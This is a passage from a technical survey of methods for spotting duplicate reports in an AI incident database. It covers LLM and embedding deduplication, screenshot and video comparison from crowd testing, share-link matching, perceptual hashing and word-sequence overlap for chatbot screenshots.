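Unlike a vector comparison, a large language model can read two reports together and explain why they do or don't match. *ChatGPT* (2023), a study of the chatbot's use in programming, tested it on ten pairs of reports that VSCode's developers had marked as duplicates, and it recognised only six. One of the ten pairs was "Unable to copy and paste in output terminal bash" and "Terminal has no response to typing on Codespace". The test included no unrelated pairs, so it did not measure how often ChatGPT would wrongly match reports.

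*CUPID* (2023) used ChatGPT only to pick out a report's keywords, then used REP to search with them. Its recall@10 was between 60% and 65% on three datasets, higher than that of the methods it was compared with.

Newer systems often use the language model to decide whether two reports are duplicates, but only after a method that needs less computation has ruled out most pairs. The AI Incident Database's 6,173 reports form about 19 million pairs, far too many to send to a model one at a time. *PROBE* has the strongest recent result for this approach. Its first stage calculates six measures of similarity, including embeddings of the descriptions and overlap between the lines of code, and keeps a pair if any measure passes its threshold. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash then judges whether fixing the cause of one bug would also fix the other.

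In a test on 17,177 pairs, 67 of which experts judged to be true matches, the first stage discarded over 97% of the pairs but none of the matches. The model classified the remaining pairs five times, each time finding 65 or 66 of the matches and reporting at most one false match. The whole procedure cost $5–8 per thousand bug reports checked.

It is important that the first stage return many candidates, because the model can reject bad ones but can't recover a match that the first stage leaves out. *Stack Trace-Based Crash Deduplication with Transformer Adaptation* (2025) makes this point about crash reports. If the first stage includes the right incident for 80 of 100 new reports, and the model recognises it 95% of the time, the system correctly matches 76 reports, and a better model could raise that to 80 at most.

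Matching reports is also easier in *PROBE* than in an incident database. Language models wrote both bug reports in each comparison, in a fixed format with a description, a code extract and line numbers. Two such reports probably differ less in style than a news article and an angry post about the same incident, and incident reports have no line of code that could show whether they match.

In *TianoForge*, Siavash, Boult and Moin (2026) tested a similar arrangement on 75 human-written reports about EDK II, software that helps computers start up. BM25 and embeddings together supplied five candidates for each report, and a language model decided whether any was a duplicate. The researchers instructed the model to require the same root cause, not just a shared topic, and to answer no when in doubt.

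Most of the ten models Siavash and colleagues tried found one of the two known duplicate pairs. The models differed mainly in false alarms. Three raised none, while GPT-4o wrongly flagged about three reports per run on average. When the researchers added examples of past duplicates from the project's older tracker, GPT-4o's false alarms rose to about 17, and most other models also got worse. Two pairs are far too few to rank the models. The researchers also found those pairs by checking reports the models had flagged, so a duplicate that every model missed would not have counted against any of them. The false alarms are still a useful warning that examples from a different collection can make an apparently careful instruction less reliable.

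An incident database could keep *PROBE*'s two stages, much as the OECD's monitor does. Its maintainers would have to change the instruction to ask about the event instead of the repair, and then test the model again.

Developers now have some of these methods in everyday tools. In January 2026, GitHub introduced a search that matches issues by meaning, and reported that its results were 39% better than those of its keyword search (GitHub, 2026). In June, GitHub's form for new issues began suggesting up to three possible duplicates as the user filled it in (GitHub, *Detecting Duplicate Issues*, 2026). The user can ignore the suggestions and carry on. This is a sensible default for an incident database too, because a person still decides whether a report is a duplicate.

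### A direct test on the AI Incident Database

Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025), in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, tried word matching and embeddings on the AI Incident Database. They used a copy from 28 October 2024 and removed the issues, which left 815 incidents and 3,805 reports. They used 75% of the data for training, 12.5% for validation and the remaining 475 reports for the test. For each test report, the program combined the title and full text, compared the result with the title and description of every incident, and ranked the incidents by similarity.

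Their "accuracy at k" is the same measure as recall@k.

| Method | Accuracy at 3 | Accuracy at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.584 | 0.666 |
| BM25 with generated queries | 0.704 | 0.790 |
| Best cross-encoder | 0.666 | 0.837 |
| Best embedding network | 0.982 | 0.990 |
| Best embedding network, titles only | 0.772 | 0.855 |

Generated queries are questions a language model writes about a text to give BM25 more words to match. A cross-encoder is a network that takes both texts together and outputs a single score. It did much worse here than the embeddings, so processing a pair together does not guarantee a more accurate score.

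The difference between 0.584 and 0.982 suggests that the lexical gap is a real problem for incident reports and that embeddings can largely close it. However, the comparison was uneven, because Russo and colleagues fine-tuned the embedding networks and cross-encoders on reports from the database, while BM25 had no such training. REP, which learns from past duplicates, would have been a stronger baseline. They also did not test the embedding networks without fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from that training.

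Russo and colleagues do not give an accuracy for the first suggestion alone, but we can estimate it from their mean reciprocal rank, which gives a report 1 point if the right incident comes first, 1/2 if it comes second and 1/3 if it comes third. The average was 0.963, and 98.2% of reports had a match in the top three, so between 94% and 96% must have had it in first place. The older tool by Broce and colleagues had already reached about 94% in 2022 with an off-the-shelf network. The tests differ in several ways, but embeddings seem to have matched news coverage to incidents quite well before anyone fine-tuned them for it.

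The 2022 tool represented an incident by averaging the vectors of all its reports, and the tool's developers suspected that incidents with few reports were less likely to score highly. Russo and colleagues avoided this by comparing each report with the incident's description, but this causes a different problem.

### Why a new submission is harder

As in the test of the 2022 tool, every report in this test belonged to an incident already on file. This is a large omission, because roughly one report in five (815 of 3,805) was the first for its incident and had no record to join when it arrived. The program would still have shown an editor three suggestions for each of these, all of them wrong. To know whether the tool would save time, we would need to know how often a score threshold could separate first reports from the rest.

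The same first reports raise a second difficulty, which is that editors write an incident's description after reading about the event, so a test report may have supplied some of the words it is compared with. Russo and colleagues give the example of a robot that punctured a can of bear repellent in an Amazon warehouse. The incident's description and one of its reports both contain the words "hospitalized after a robot punctured a can of". If the editor took the phrase from that report, the program is partly matching a text with its own summary. Such copying can't explain the whole result, because BM25 would also have benefited from it and still failed on four reports in ten. But a fair test would use only descriptions written before the report arrived.

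Training may have given the networks another advantage. The training set contained 2,855 reports, almost exactly 75% of the total, which suggests that the researchers split the data by report rather than by incident. If they did so at random, one article about the bear repellent could be in the test set while others were in the training set. For a test report with four others on the same incident, the chance that none of the four was in the training set is about 0.4%. The networks could therefore have learned to recognize particular incidents, and might do less well on new ones.

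This is partly realistic, since a working database could also train on the reports it already holds. Another experiment suggests that the effect is limited. When Russo and colleagues trained a network on only the 571 earliest reports, its accuracy at 3 was 0.921. It fell to 0.883 with 1,713 reports and rose to 0.953 with all 2,855. The main test reached 0.982 with a training set of the same size, and they do not explain the difference. A figure closer to 95% may be a safer estimate, even for the kind of report they tested.

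Those reports were mostly articles. Reports below the median length did slightly better than longer ones, with an accuracy at 3 of 0.989 against 0.973, but even a short article says who did what and where. The test with titles alone is a better guide to how the program would handle a post, and accuracy at 3 dropped to 0.772 in that test. Even that figure is probably optimistic, because a headline writer tries to name the company and the failure, while someone who posts a screenshot can rely on readers to look at it.

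This may also be why the all-mpnet-base-v2 network did much better on incidents than on bug reports. It reached 0.985 at five suggestions here, compared with about 0.4 in the tests by Philippi Rosane and colleagues. Those tests used a stricter measure and many more candidates, which explains some of the difference. But two articles about one event usually repeat its main facts, while two users who run into the same bug may have only the bug in common.

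The repost of the coat screenshot would be a much harder test than either. An embedding of its joke might lead an editor to other jokes about small print, but the embedding contains no information about the coat.

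## Combining screenshots with text in software bug reports

A program that compared pictures as well as text could still match the coat screenshot when the caption is only a joke. Software researchers have tried comparing both in crowd testing, where a company pays many strangers to try an app and report what goes wrong. A typical report is a short description with a screenshot, and several people often report the same bug.

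In *Cutting Away the Confusion From Crowdtesting* (2018), Wang, Li and colleagues studied the crowd-testing platform of Baidu, the Chinese search company. On average, 82% of the reports in a project had at least one duplicate and 94% had a screenshot. Baidu's own testers needed almost a full working day to find the duplicates among 500 reports. To speed this up, Wang and colleagues built SETU, a program that compares the reports' screenshots and text.

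### Similar words, similar screens

Two pairs of reports about a sports app show why it helps to combine screenshots with text. In the first pair, both people had tried and failed to share a rope-skipping record on the social network Qzone. Their descriptions used nearly the same words, so a text search would probably have matched them. But these were different bugs, and the screenshots showed that one person was looking at a leaderboard and the other at the details of a single record.

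The second pair of reports had nearly identical screenshots but described unrelated bugs, so a program that compared only the screenshots would have wrongly matched them. One user's step count rose by only ten during a ten-minute walk, then rose by many more while the user sat in a chair. The other user could see a step record for that day but none for the week.

Wang and colleagues concluded that a screenshot mainly shows where in the app the problem occurred, while the text describes what went wrong. SETU depends on this assumption, so we need to check whether it also holds for chatbots.

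### How SETU ranks possible duplicates

SETU represents each report with four vectors. The first has 128 numbers for the structure of the screenshot, meaning how lines and shapes are arranged in each region. The second has 189 numbers for the main colours in each cell of a grid laid over the screenshot. The other two represent the text, one using TF-IDF and the other averaging the vectors for individual words (word embeddings).

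For a new report, SETU calculates the cosine similarity of each vector with its counterpart in every older report from the same project. It then averages the results:

screenshot score = (structure + colour) / 2

text score = (TF-IDF + word embedding) / 2

total score = (screenshot score + text score) / 2

SETU puts older reports with a screenshot score above a threshold into a first class and ranks them by text score alone. It puts the rest into a second class, ranks them by total score, and lists them after the first class. Wang and colleagues set each project's threshold to the value that worked best on the other projects, which was 0.94 for ten projects and 0.92 for two.

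Suppose someone testing a shopping app reports that the Pay button on the basket page does nothing. There are three older reports, all invented:

- **X** shows the basket page and describes the dead button in other words.
- **Y** shows the basket page and complains about a wrong delivery charge.
- **Z** describes a dead Pay button in nearly the same words as the new report, but shows the gift-card page.

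| | Structure | Colour | Screenshot score | TF-IDF | Word embedding | Text score | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.685 |
| Y | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| Z | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.825 |

With a threshold of 0.94, X and Y enter the first class. X ranks first because its text score is higher than Y's, and Z ranks last. The screenshot filter has prevented a mistake, because SETU would have put Z first if it had ranked all three by total score.

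The filter can rank a true duplicate too low, though. Y also ranks above Z, and would no matter how closely Z's wording matched the new report. If Z were the same bug on a phone with a different colour theme, SETU would still list it after every report that showed the basket page.

Wang and colleagues also tried adding the screenshot and text scores, multiplying them, and filtering by text first. SETU did better in 131 of 180 statistical comparisons with these alternatives, and the difference was negligible in the other 49.

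### How well SETU worked

The test covered 3,689 reports from 12 projects that closed in the first ten days of June 2017. Baidu's testers had already labelled each report with the bug it described. One tester relabelled a sample from four projects without seeing the original labels, and the new labels differed from the originals by less than 4% in each project.

Wang and colleagues compared SETU with three methods designed for ordinary bug reports. IR-EM combines TF-IDF with word embeddings, DBTM adds a statistical model of topics, and NextBug considers only reports about the same component. IR-EM and NextBug normally use fields that crowd-testing reports lack, so the researchers substituted the testing task's number. They also reimplemented all three methods because the originals were not public. The table gives recall@1, and its last column is a simple average across the 12 projects.

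| Method | Lowest project | Highest project | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| SETU | 0.440 | 0.792 | 0.65 |
| IR-EM | 0.174 | 0.640 | 0.48 |
| DBTM | 0.193 | 0.537 | 0.44 |
| NextBug | 0.223 | 0.523 | 0.40 |
| SETU's text score only | 0.174 | 0.640 | 0.47 |
| SETU's screenshot score only | 0.105 | 0.614 | 0.39 |

SETU's recall@5 ranged from 0.666 to 0.927. Text alone beat screenshots alone in 10 of the 12 projects, but combining them beat both in every project. This is good evidence that screenshots of ordinary apps contain information that the descriptions lack.

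The exact figures are a poor guide to performance on an incident database. SETU searched only a few hundred reports at a time, and many of them were duplicates. In the music project, 31% of all possible pairs were duplicates, so a random suggestion would have been right nearly a third of the time, whereas in the much larger AI Incident Database it would almost never be right.

The safety project's results are also hard to explain. Although 23% of its pairs were duplicates, the first suggestion was a match only 17% of the time using text alone and 18% using screenshots alone, both worse than chance. SETU reached 54% on the same reports.

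The researchers also removed each of the four features in turn. Removing the word embeddings reduced performance the most, and in the language project it cut recall@1 from 0.440 to 0.099. Removing a picture feature sometimes improved the results. Removing colour raised recall@1 from 0.729 to 0.760 in the news project, and removing structure raised it from 0.549 to 0.575 in the health project and from 0.440 to 0.480 in the language project.

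Wang and colleagues looked at the screenshots to find out why. Many apps have a uniform design, so pages with different functions can have almost the same colours or arrangement. Screenshots alone did worst in the health and language projects (recall@1 of 0.138 and 0.105), where the arrangement varied little.

### Reports without a screenshot

SETU uses a blank picture for any report without a screenshot, so in effect it treats two reports that both lack screenshots as strongly similar. Their picture vectors are identical, which would ordinarily give them a screenshot score of 1 and put each in the other's first class. A report with a screenshot will usually score low against a blank picture and fall into the second class.

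At Baidu this mattered little, because only 6% of reports lacked a screenshot. In a database of mostly news articles, it could be a serious problem. Suppose a journalist's article about the coat arrives without a picture, and the customer's post with her screenshot is already in the database. SETU would rank every report without a picture above the customer's post, even if the article quoted that post word for word.

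If either report lacks a screenshot, the program can leave out the screenshot score and rank the pair by text alone. It would then need a fair way to compare text scores with the combined scores of other pairs, because a text score of 0.6 and a combined score of 0.6 may not be equally strong evidence of a duplicate.

### Reading the parts of a screenshot

SETU measures the picture as a whole, so a change anywhere in it can affect the score. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2021), in *Prioritize Crowdsourced Test Reports via Deep Screenshot Understanding*, describe several cases where this goes wrong. Three people reported that a music app did not show their songs, but their screenshots had blue, white and green themes. Another person sent a screenshot of the same page as one of the three, but complained that plugging in headphones raised the volume.

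In a different app, two people saw a message that their comment had failed, although the comment appeared in the list. Their screenshots showed different photographs and comments, but the relevant part was a small pop-up at the bottom with the failure message.

Yu and colleagues built a program called DeepPrior that divides a screenshot into widgets, which are elements such as buttons, checkboxes and pieces of text. It works as follows:

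1. A text classifier separates the sentences that describe the bug from those that list the steps to reproduce it.
2. The program picks out the widget that the description mentions and looks for the same words in the screenshot. If it finds no match, a neural network generates a short description of what each widget does, and the program uses those descriptions instead.
3. The widget it finds is the "problem widget". The rest are context, and the program counts how many there are of each of 14 types.
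4. The program compares the reports' problem widgets, bug descriptions, widget counts and steps, and combines the results.

The combination gives the bug and its context separate weights:

similarity = γ × bug similarity + (1 − γ) × context similarity

The bug similarity comes from the problem widget and the description, and the context similarity from the widget counts and the steps. Here γ is between 0 and 1, and a high value lets the two failed comments match through their pop-ups even though the photographs differ.

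DeepPrior orders bug reports so that a developer sees many different bugs early, but it does not label reports as duplicates. It builds the order by repeatedly choosing the report least like those already on the list. Yu and colleagues tested it on 536 reports from ten apps, using a score that is close to 1 when the first report of each bug comes early. DeepPrior averaged 0.893, compared with 0.863 for an earlier method that also used screenshots, 0.706 for a random order, and 0.956 for the best possible order. The screenshot analysis alone scored 0.857, so adding the text helped.

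These results suggest a modest gain from reading the parts of a screenshot, but they don't show how often DeepPrior would match two reports correctly. Yu and colleagues limit their claims to apps that arrange content in a grid or a list. A chat window is a list of messages, so it should qualify.

### Comparing screen recordings

Some users send a screen recording instead of a screenshot. In *It Takes Two to TANGO*, Cooper, Bernal-Cárdenas and colleagues (2021) built Tango, a program that looks for duplicates among such recordings without using any written description.

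Tango takes several frames from each second of a screen recording, and a neural network turns each frame into a vector. Tango then matches each frame to the nearest of 1,000 typical screens, called visual words, and applies TF-IDF to the recording as if it were a text made of those words. Separately, it extracts the on-screen text and compares that with TF-IDF too. The final score gives the images a weight of 0.8 and the on-screen text 0.2.

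The test used 180 recordings of 60 bugs in six Android apps. Cooper and colleagues had inserted 50 of the bugs with an automatic tool. In each of 4,860 trials, Tango compared one recording with 13 others from the same app, two of which showed the same bug as the first recording.

| What Tango compared | First suggestion correct | Correct match in first two |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures only | 61.6% | 78.0% |
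| On-screen words only | 54.1% | 72.6% |
| Both | 62.2% | 78.5% |
| Both, but pictures only where words did not help | 67.7% | 83.0% |

Tango ranked duplicates better using words than using pictures in four of the six apps, but much worse in the other two. One of these was a time tracker, in which recordings of the same bug shared 86.0% of their vocabulary and recordings of different bugs shared 86.3%. Its screens always had much the same labels, so the words were almost no help in telling bugs apart.

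The last row of the table shows how Cooper and colleagues dealt with this. For each app, they measured how much more vocabulary duplicates shared than non-duplicates did. If the difference was below 12.8 percentage points, Tango ignored the words. They chose that cutoff using the same six apps, so the 67.7% is probably a little high. Still, it is a good idea to check first which kind of evidence separates known duplicates from non-duplicates.

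*Semantic GUI Scene Learning and Video Alignment* (Yan, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes Janus, a later program by an overlapping team. Its neural network captures more of a screen's overall layout, and its text reader misses fewer words. Janus also gives more weight to matching frames near the end of both recordings, where the bug usually appears. A match halfway through both recordings counts a quarter as much (½ × ½) as a match between the final frames.

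Yan and colleagues tested Janus on 270 recordings of 90 bugs in nine apps. Its mean reciprocal rank was 0.898, against 0.827 for Tango. On average, the first duplicate appeared at position 1.38 in Janus's list and 1.60 in Tango's. As in the earlier test, each list had only 13 recordings, far fewer than a real database would contain.

The most relevant result for chatbots comes from Firefox Focus, a web browser, where Janus did worse than Tango when both compared only pictures (a mean reciprocal rank of 0.869 versus 0.911). Firefox Focus was the only one of the three newly added apps in which the content on the screen changed from user to user, and people who reproduced the same bug had visited different websites. Yan and colleagues attribute Janus's lower score to its emphasis on overall layout, because duplicates showed pages with very different layouts. Adding the on-screen words and the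 order of the frames raised Janus's score to 0.947.

### What newer models add

General-purpose models can now replace many of these hand-built features. *LLM-Guided Crowdsourced Test Report Clustering* turns the text into vectors with a language model such as GPT-4, and the screenshots with CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. It uses the similarities between these vectors to set rules for which reports must be grouped together and which must be kept apart. This method performed significantly better than traditional ones in the study.

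Crowd-testing reports also resemble posts about chatbots more closely than most bug reports do. *Prioritization Method for Crowdsourced Test Report by Integrating Text and Image Information* (Tu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) notes that crowd workers often write little and attach many screenshots.

Adding images to the comparison doesn't always help. *Negative Results of Image Processing for Identifying Duplicate Questions on Stack Overflow* (Ahmed, Datta and Nayebi, 2024) tested this on a question-and-answer site for programmers. The study took a text-based method published in 2016 and added text extracted from the images, captions from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision, or both. The average improvement was only about 1%, even though every question in the data had an image.

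One possible reason is that programmers asking for help usually describe the problem at length and paste in code, so the image may repeat the text. A chatbot screenshot posted under a one-line joke can add much more. Still, Ahmed and colleagues' result is a reason to measure the gain from using images on incident reports before building a complicated system.

A multimodal model, which takes both text and images as input, could also compare two screenshots and judge whether they match, but it may miss the part of the image that matters. *VisualRepair* (2026), a study of automatic bug repair, found that such models frequently failed to locate the faulty region, particularly at the edge of a crowded screenshot. They could also miss an important detail in a chatbot screenshot, such as a small date or a model name in the corner.

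### Why chat screenshots are different

In most apps, different functions have different screens, so the screen helps identify the bug. A chat app uses much the same screen for everything, so a question about refunds and a question about delivery appear in the same layout and colours. The layout therefore identifies the product much better than it identifies the failure.

Take the customer's screenshot of the promised coat refund and suppose it is new to the database. Two older reports are already there. One is the cropped repost with the joke, and the other is a stranger's screenshot of a conversation with the same chatbot about a late parcel. The stranger has the same model of phone as the customer. With invented scores, SETU's picture comparison might look like this:

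| Compared with the customer's screenshot | Structure | Colour | Screenshot score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropped repost of the same conversation | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Unrelated conversation about a parcel | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.975 |

At a threshold of 0.94, the parcel conversation enters the first class but the repost does not. If the database held 300 full-screen screenshots of this chatbot, the repost would rank 301st at best. Lowering the threshold to 0.79 would let in the repost, but also all the others.

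Many ordinary changes to a screenshot lower the score of a true copy without changing the conversation's wording. A laptop window is wider than a phone screen, so lines break in different places and more messages fit. Dark mode turns a white background black. Cropping can remove the header or half the conversation, and a social media site may add its own frame.

Cooper and colleagues trained Tango's network to give similar vectors to cropped, recoloured and grey copies of the same app screen. They therefore expected dark mode to make little difference, although they had not tested it. A network like this should recognise the cropped repost better than SETU does. However, it would not separate the customer's conversation from the one about the parcel, and might even give them more similar vectors, because it has learned to ignore some differences between pictures.

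These networks are also unlikely to tell two conversations apart by their words, because both Tango and Janus shrink each frame to 224 × 224 pixels before the network processes it. On a phone screen 2,400 pixels high, a letter 40 pixels high would shrink to less than 4 pixels. The bubbles would still be visible, but the text in them would be unreadable. Both programs therefore need a separate text reader, which works on the frame before it is shrunk.

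The words in a chat screenshot should be much more useful than those in the time tracker from Tango's test, which showed nearly the same labels in every recording. A chat window has only a few fixed labels, and the user and the chatbot write the rest. Two unrelated conversations will seldom share whole sentences.

The weights that worked for ordinary apps would therefore be a poor choice for chats. Suppose the repost has a picture score of 0.60 and a word score of 0.90 against the customer's screenshot, while the parcel conversation has 0.98 and 0.10. With Tango's weights, the wrong conversation wins:

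- repost: 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.66
- parcel: 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.80

If we swap the weights, the repost scores 0.84 and the parcel conversation 0.28. When Janus combined pictures and words without using the order of the frames, it weighted pictures at 0.9 and words at 0.1. This was even more weight on pictures than Tango used.

These scores are invented, so a database should choose the weights from its own records. Editors could apply Tango's check to chat screenshots they have already matched. If copies of one conversation score no higher on layout than unrelated conversations in the same app do, the program should ignore layout when it compares screenshots from that app. Wang and colleagues' results for the health and language projects suggest that this will often be the case, since those apps also had many similar-looking screens.

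### Where layout still helps

The layout of a chat screenshot can show who wrote each message. Many chat apps put the user's messages on the right and the chatbot's on the left, or give them different colours. This matters because "You can return it within 60 days" is a false promise if the chatbot wrote it but may be a harmless misunderstanding if the customer did. A program could treat each bubble as a widget, as DeepPrior does with buttons, and compare questions with questions and answers with answers. It could also look for the bubble that the caption mentions, although some captions, such as a joke about small print, may not mention one.

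Layout can also suggest which product is involved when the caption doesn't name it, which would help an editor decide whether the boots case is a variant of the coat case. But layout can mislead, because two shops may buy their chat windows from one supplier and connect them to different models. A company may also redesign its chat window without changing the model.

SETU's assumption is more reasonable for AI agents that act on websites and in other apps. The screenshot may show a shopping basket if an agent orders five coats when the user asked for one, or an email if it sends a private letter to the wrong person. These screens differ because the tasks differ, so a filter based on layout would separate the two reports. Janus's extra weight on the final frames also makes sense for screen recordings, since the wrong order or the sent email will often appear near the end.

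However, agents can make the same mistake on many websites. An agent that orders too many items from both a clothes shop and a supermarket would produce very different screenshots, as people did when they visited different pages in Firefox Focus.

Sometimes the failure is in the interface. For example, a chat app might show each user the titles of strangers' conversations in a side menu. Each user would see different titles, so comparing the words would find little in common, but the unfamiliar titles would be in the same place in every screenshot. This is an ordinary software bug, and a method like DeepPrior's might detect it if the captions mention the side menu.

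Generated images are another exception. If someone asks a chatbot for a picture and posts the offensive result, the only words on the screen may be a short request. Image generators usually produce a different picture each time, so two reports with the same request probably come from one conversation if the pictures match and from two if they differ. A program that compared only words would treat both cases alike. To tell them apart, it should cut the generated picture out of the chat window and compare it separately, because the identical bubbles and buttons around it would otherwise raise the similarity score in both cases.

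## Finding copies of the same chatbot conversation

The layout of a chat screenshot is better for identifying the app than the conversation, so a database needs other ways to recognise copies (screenshots or transcripts taken from the same conversation). Some methods need almost no computation, while others run a neural network on every picture. It makes sense to start with the methods that need the least computation and use the rest only on reports that are still unmatched.

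### Matching share links

A share link contains an identifier for the page it opens. To match two reports, a program finds the links in both, follows any shortened ones to their destination, and compares the provider and the identifier. It should ignore the rest of the address, because different addresses can lead to the same page. OpenAI has changed the domain of ChatGPT's shared pages since introducing them in 2023, and Gemini links have a short and a long form. Accidental matches are very unlikely. Anthropic's *Public links for shared chats*, for example, describes each Claude link as a long random string that nobody can guess.

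This simple check can find many duplicates. Li, Liang and colleagues (2025) gathered 7,838 records of ChatGPT share links from GitHub for *Unveiling the Role of ChatGPT in Software Development*. After they removed invalid links and non-English conversations, 3,590 records remained, of which 1,043 (29%) were duplicates. In some cases, a programmer had pasted the same link into several files.

Links also break. Li and colleagues found that 1,869 of the original records were invalid, including 1,321 of the 2,352 from GitHub's issue pages. Some addresses were malformed, and some users had stopped sharing the conversation. Two reports that cite the same deleted page still match because they share its identifier. Comparing that page with a screenshot requires a dated copy, so a database should save one as soon as a report arrives.

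A dated copy also helps because the page behind a link may change. According to OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, someone who shares a conversation from a personal account can later update what the link shows. Google says continuing a Gemini chat does not change the page already shared.

Two different links can come from the same conversation. A ChatGPT link may show a single answer instead of the whole exchange, so one person could share different parts separately. Anyone who opens a shared ChatGPT conversation can also continue it in their own account, which creates a separate conversation with the same beginning. If a stranger did this with the coat conversation and shared the result, the customer's messages would appear on both pages.

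The person who created the links can tell whether they come from the same conversation, because OpenAI's data export lists each shared link's identifier beside that of its conversation. Some shared pages also record when each message was sent. In *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected 142,808 shared conversations from five chatbots and could extract these times for ChatGPT and Grok, but not for Perplexity, Gemini or Claude. If the times and words on two pages match, the messages almost certainly have a common origin.

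### Fingerprints of files and pictures

Most posts contain a screenshot and no link. The test for these that takes the least computation is to compare cryptographic hashes, which are short codes that a program calculates from every byte of a file. Identical files always produce the same code, and two different files practically never do. But changing a single bit produces a completely different code, so this test finds only exact copies and misses a screenshot that someone has cropped or saved again at a lower quality.

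A perceptual hash describes what the picture looks like. The popular method pHash works roughly as follows:

1. Shrink the picture to a small grey square.
2. Measure its broad patterns of light and dark, ignoring fine detail.
3. Write 1 for each pattern that is stronger than the median and 0 for each that is weaker, giving 64 digits (bits).
4. Count the positions at which two pictures' codes differ. This count is the Hamming distance.

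For example, 10110010 and 10110110 differ in one position, so their distance is 1. PDQ, which Facebook developed from pHash, uses 256 bits.

In *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, McKeown and Buchanan (2022) altered 250,000 photographs and compared each with its original. The table shows the average distances they found, converted into bits.

| Change to the photograph | pHash, of 64 bits | PDQ, of 256 bits |
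|---|---|---|
| Heavy JPEG compression | 0.3 | 2 |
| Enlargement to 150% | 0.1 | 6 |
| Small watermark | 8 | 26 |
| Crop of 5% from each side | 11 | 83 |
| Black border of 30 pixels | 17 | 101 |
| A different photograph | 31 | 128 |

Whether the hash still matches after these changes depends on the distance threshold. *PIXELMOD* (Paudel, Ling and colleagues, 2024), a study of misleading pictures on Twitter, notes that earlier researchers accepted distances of up to 6 or 8 for pHash, and that PDQ's developers suggest 32. Compression and enlargement keep the distance well within those limits, but cropping just 5% from each side exceeds them on average.

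*PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (2019), a test of Facebook's methods, also found that cropping greatly reduced PDQ's performance. It suggests treating cropping as a deliberate attempt to avoid detection. That may be reasonable for banned photographs, but people routinely crop chat screenshots to hide a name or make the words legible on a phone.

Perceptual hashes also produce false matches on plain backgrounds, which most chat windows have. *Understanding the Use of Fauxtography on Social Media* (2020) excluded screenshots for this reason. In *MONET* (2026), which describes a large collection of images, the pHash values for pictures of a shoe, a memory card and a pill on white backgrounds differ by only one bit. In *Carl-Hauser* (2019), a comparison of image-matching tools, a related hash matched a blank white page to a Microsoft login form.

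Paudel and colleagues reduced such errors by also comparing the words in the pictures. In a search for pictures similar to 50 samples, hashes with loose thresholds returned 11,825 candidates, and comparing the words as well cut these to 9,785. Their full system, PIXELMOD, uses a hash to find lookalikes and then discards those whose text differs. Starting from 959 tweets with misleading images about the 2020 US election, it found 40,244 more, with a false positive rate of 0.99% and a false negative rate of 2.06%.

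That is a good result, but PIXELMOD reads text only from pictures that pass the hash test, so a heavily cropped copy may never reach the text comparison. Twitter users were posting about 50 million tweets a day, so the first filter had to use little computation. An incident database with several thousand reports is small enough that it could read the text in every screenshot.

### Copy detectors that learn from edited pictures

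A learned image-copy detector is a neural network trained, like Tango's, to give similar vectors to edited versions of the same picture. The edits can include cropping the picture, changing its colours, distorting it or pasting it into another picture. *MONET* used one such detector, SSCD, to find copies that pHash missed, including large crops.

Lu, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Copied Pixels and Regularizing Patch Affinity in Copy Detection*, trained two detectors. Their "descriptor" turns each picture into a vector. Their slower "matcher" processes two pictures together, as a cross-encoder does with texts, and predicts whether they share copied material. During training, their program edited pictures and recorded where each pixel moved, so that the network could learn which small regions of the original and the edited copy corresponded.

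In tests on DISC21, a standard benchmark with a million reference images, the descriptor found 68.4% of the copies and the matcher found 83.9%, with the threshold set so that 90% of the reported matches were correct. The benchmark is fairly realistic for incident reports because most of its query images have no copy in the collection. *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection* (2022), which introduced SSCD, used 50,000 queries, of which only 10,000 were true copies.

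Comparing regions seems particularly useful for crops. *Results and findings of the 2021 Image Similarity Challenge* (2022) reports that comparing regions significantly improved detection over using one vector for the whole picture. This method might find B, the cropped repost, inside A, the customer's original screenshot.

However, two conversations in the same app also share regions such as the header and the input box. The letters themselves can also mislead a program that looks for small matching details. *Carl-Hauser* gives an example of an older method of this kind wrongly matching two web pages because of their text and font. DISC21 does not measure how often a detector would confuse two chats in the same app, so an editor or a text comparison should check the detector's matches. Image detectors are still useful for screenshots whose words are too blurred to read.

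### Comparing the words

Reading the text takes more computation than hashing the picture, but it makes the phone, the colours and the line breaks irrelevant. It also puts screenshots, transcripts and shared pages into one form. The procedure has five steps:

1. Extract the words from the screenshot.
2. Mark which words belong to the user, the chatbot and the app.
3. Remove the app's words, capital letters, punctuation and line breaks.
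4. List every sequence of five consecutive words.
5. Count the sequences that two texts have in common.

The sentence "You can return it within 60 days for a full refund" has 11 words and contains seven five-word sequences. The first two are "you can return it within" and "can return it within 60". Comparing single words would work poorly because nearly every conversation about returns contains "refund" and "days", whereas the same five words in the same order are much less common.

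Suppose the customer's conversation was 2,000 words long. Her share link, C, shows all of it, her screenshot A shows 120 words, and B's crop keeps 45 of those. If no sequence occurs twice, a text has four fewer sequences than words, so C has 1,996, A has 116 and B has 41. Two measures express the overlap:

Jaccard similarity = sequences in both texts / sequences in either text

containment = sequences in both texts / sequences in the shorter text

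| Pair | Shared sequences | Jaccard similarity | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 116 | 116/1,996 = 0.06 | 116/116 = 1 |
| B and C | 41 | 41/1,996 = 0.02 | 41/41 = 1 |
| A and B | 41 | 41/116 = 0.35 | 41/41 = 1 |

All three are perfect matches on the available evidence, but their Jaccard scores range from 0.02 to 0.35 because the score falls when one text is much longer than the other. Lowering the threshold to 0.02 would also match unrelated texts. For example, two unrelated 120-word screenshots that share only the apology "I'm sorry, but I can't help you with that" have five sequences in common out of 227, which also gives a Jaccard similarity of 0.02. Containment is the better measure for cropped evidence because it gives this unrelated pair only 5/116, or 0.04, far below the true copies.

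Many screenshots probably crop out much of the conversation, since chatbot answers are often long. The average answer in ShareChat was 1,115 tokens (words or fragments of words), and few phones could show that much text at once.

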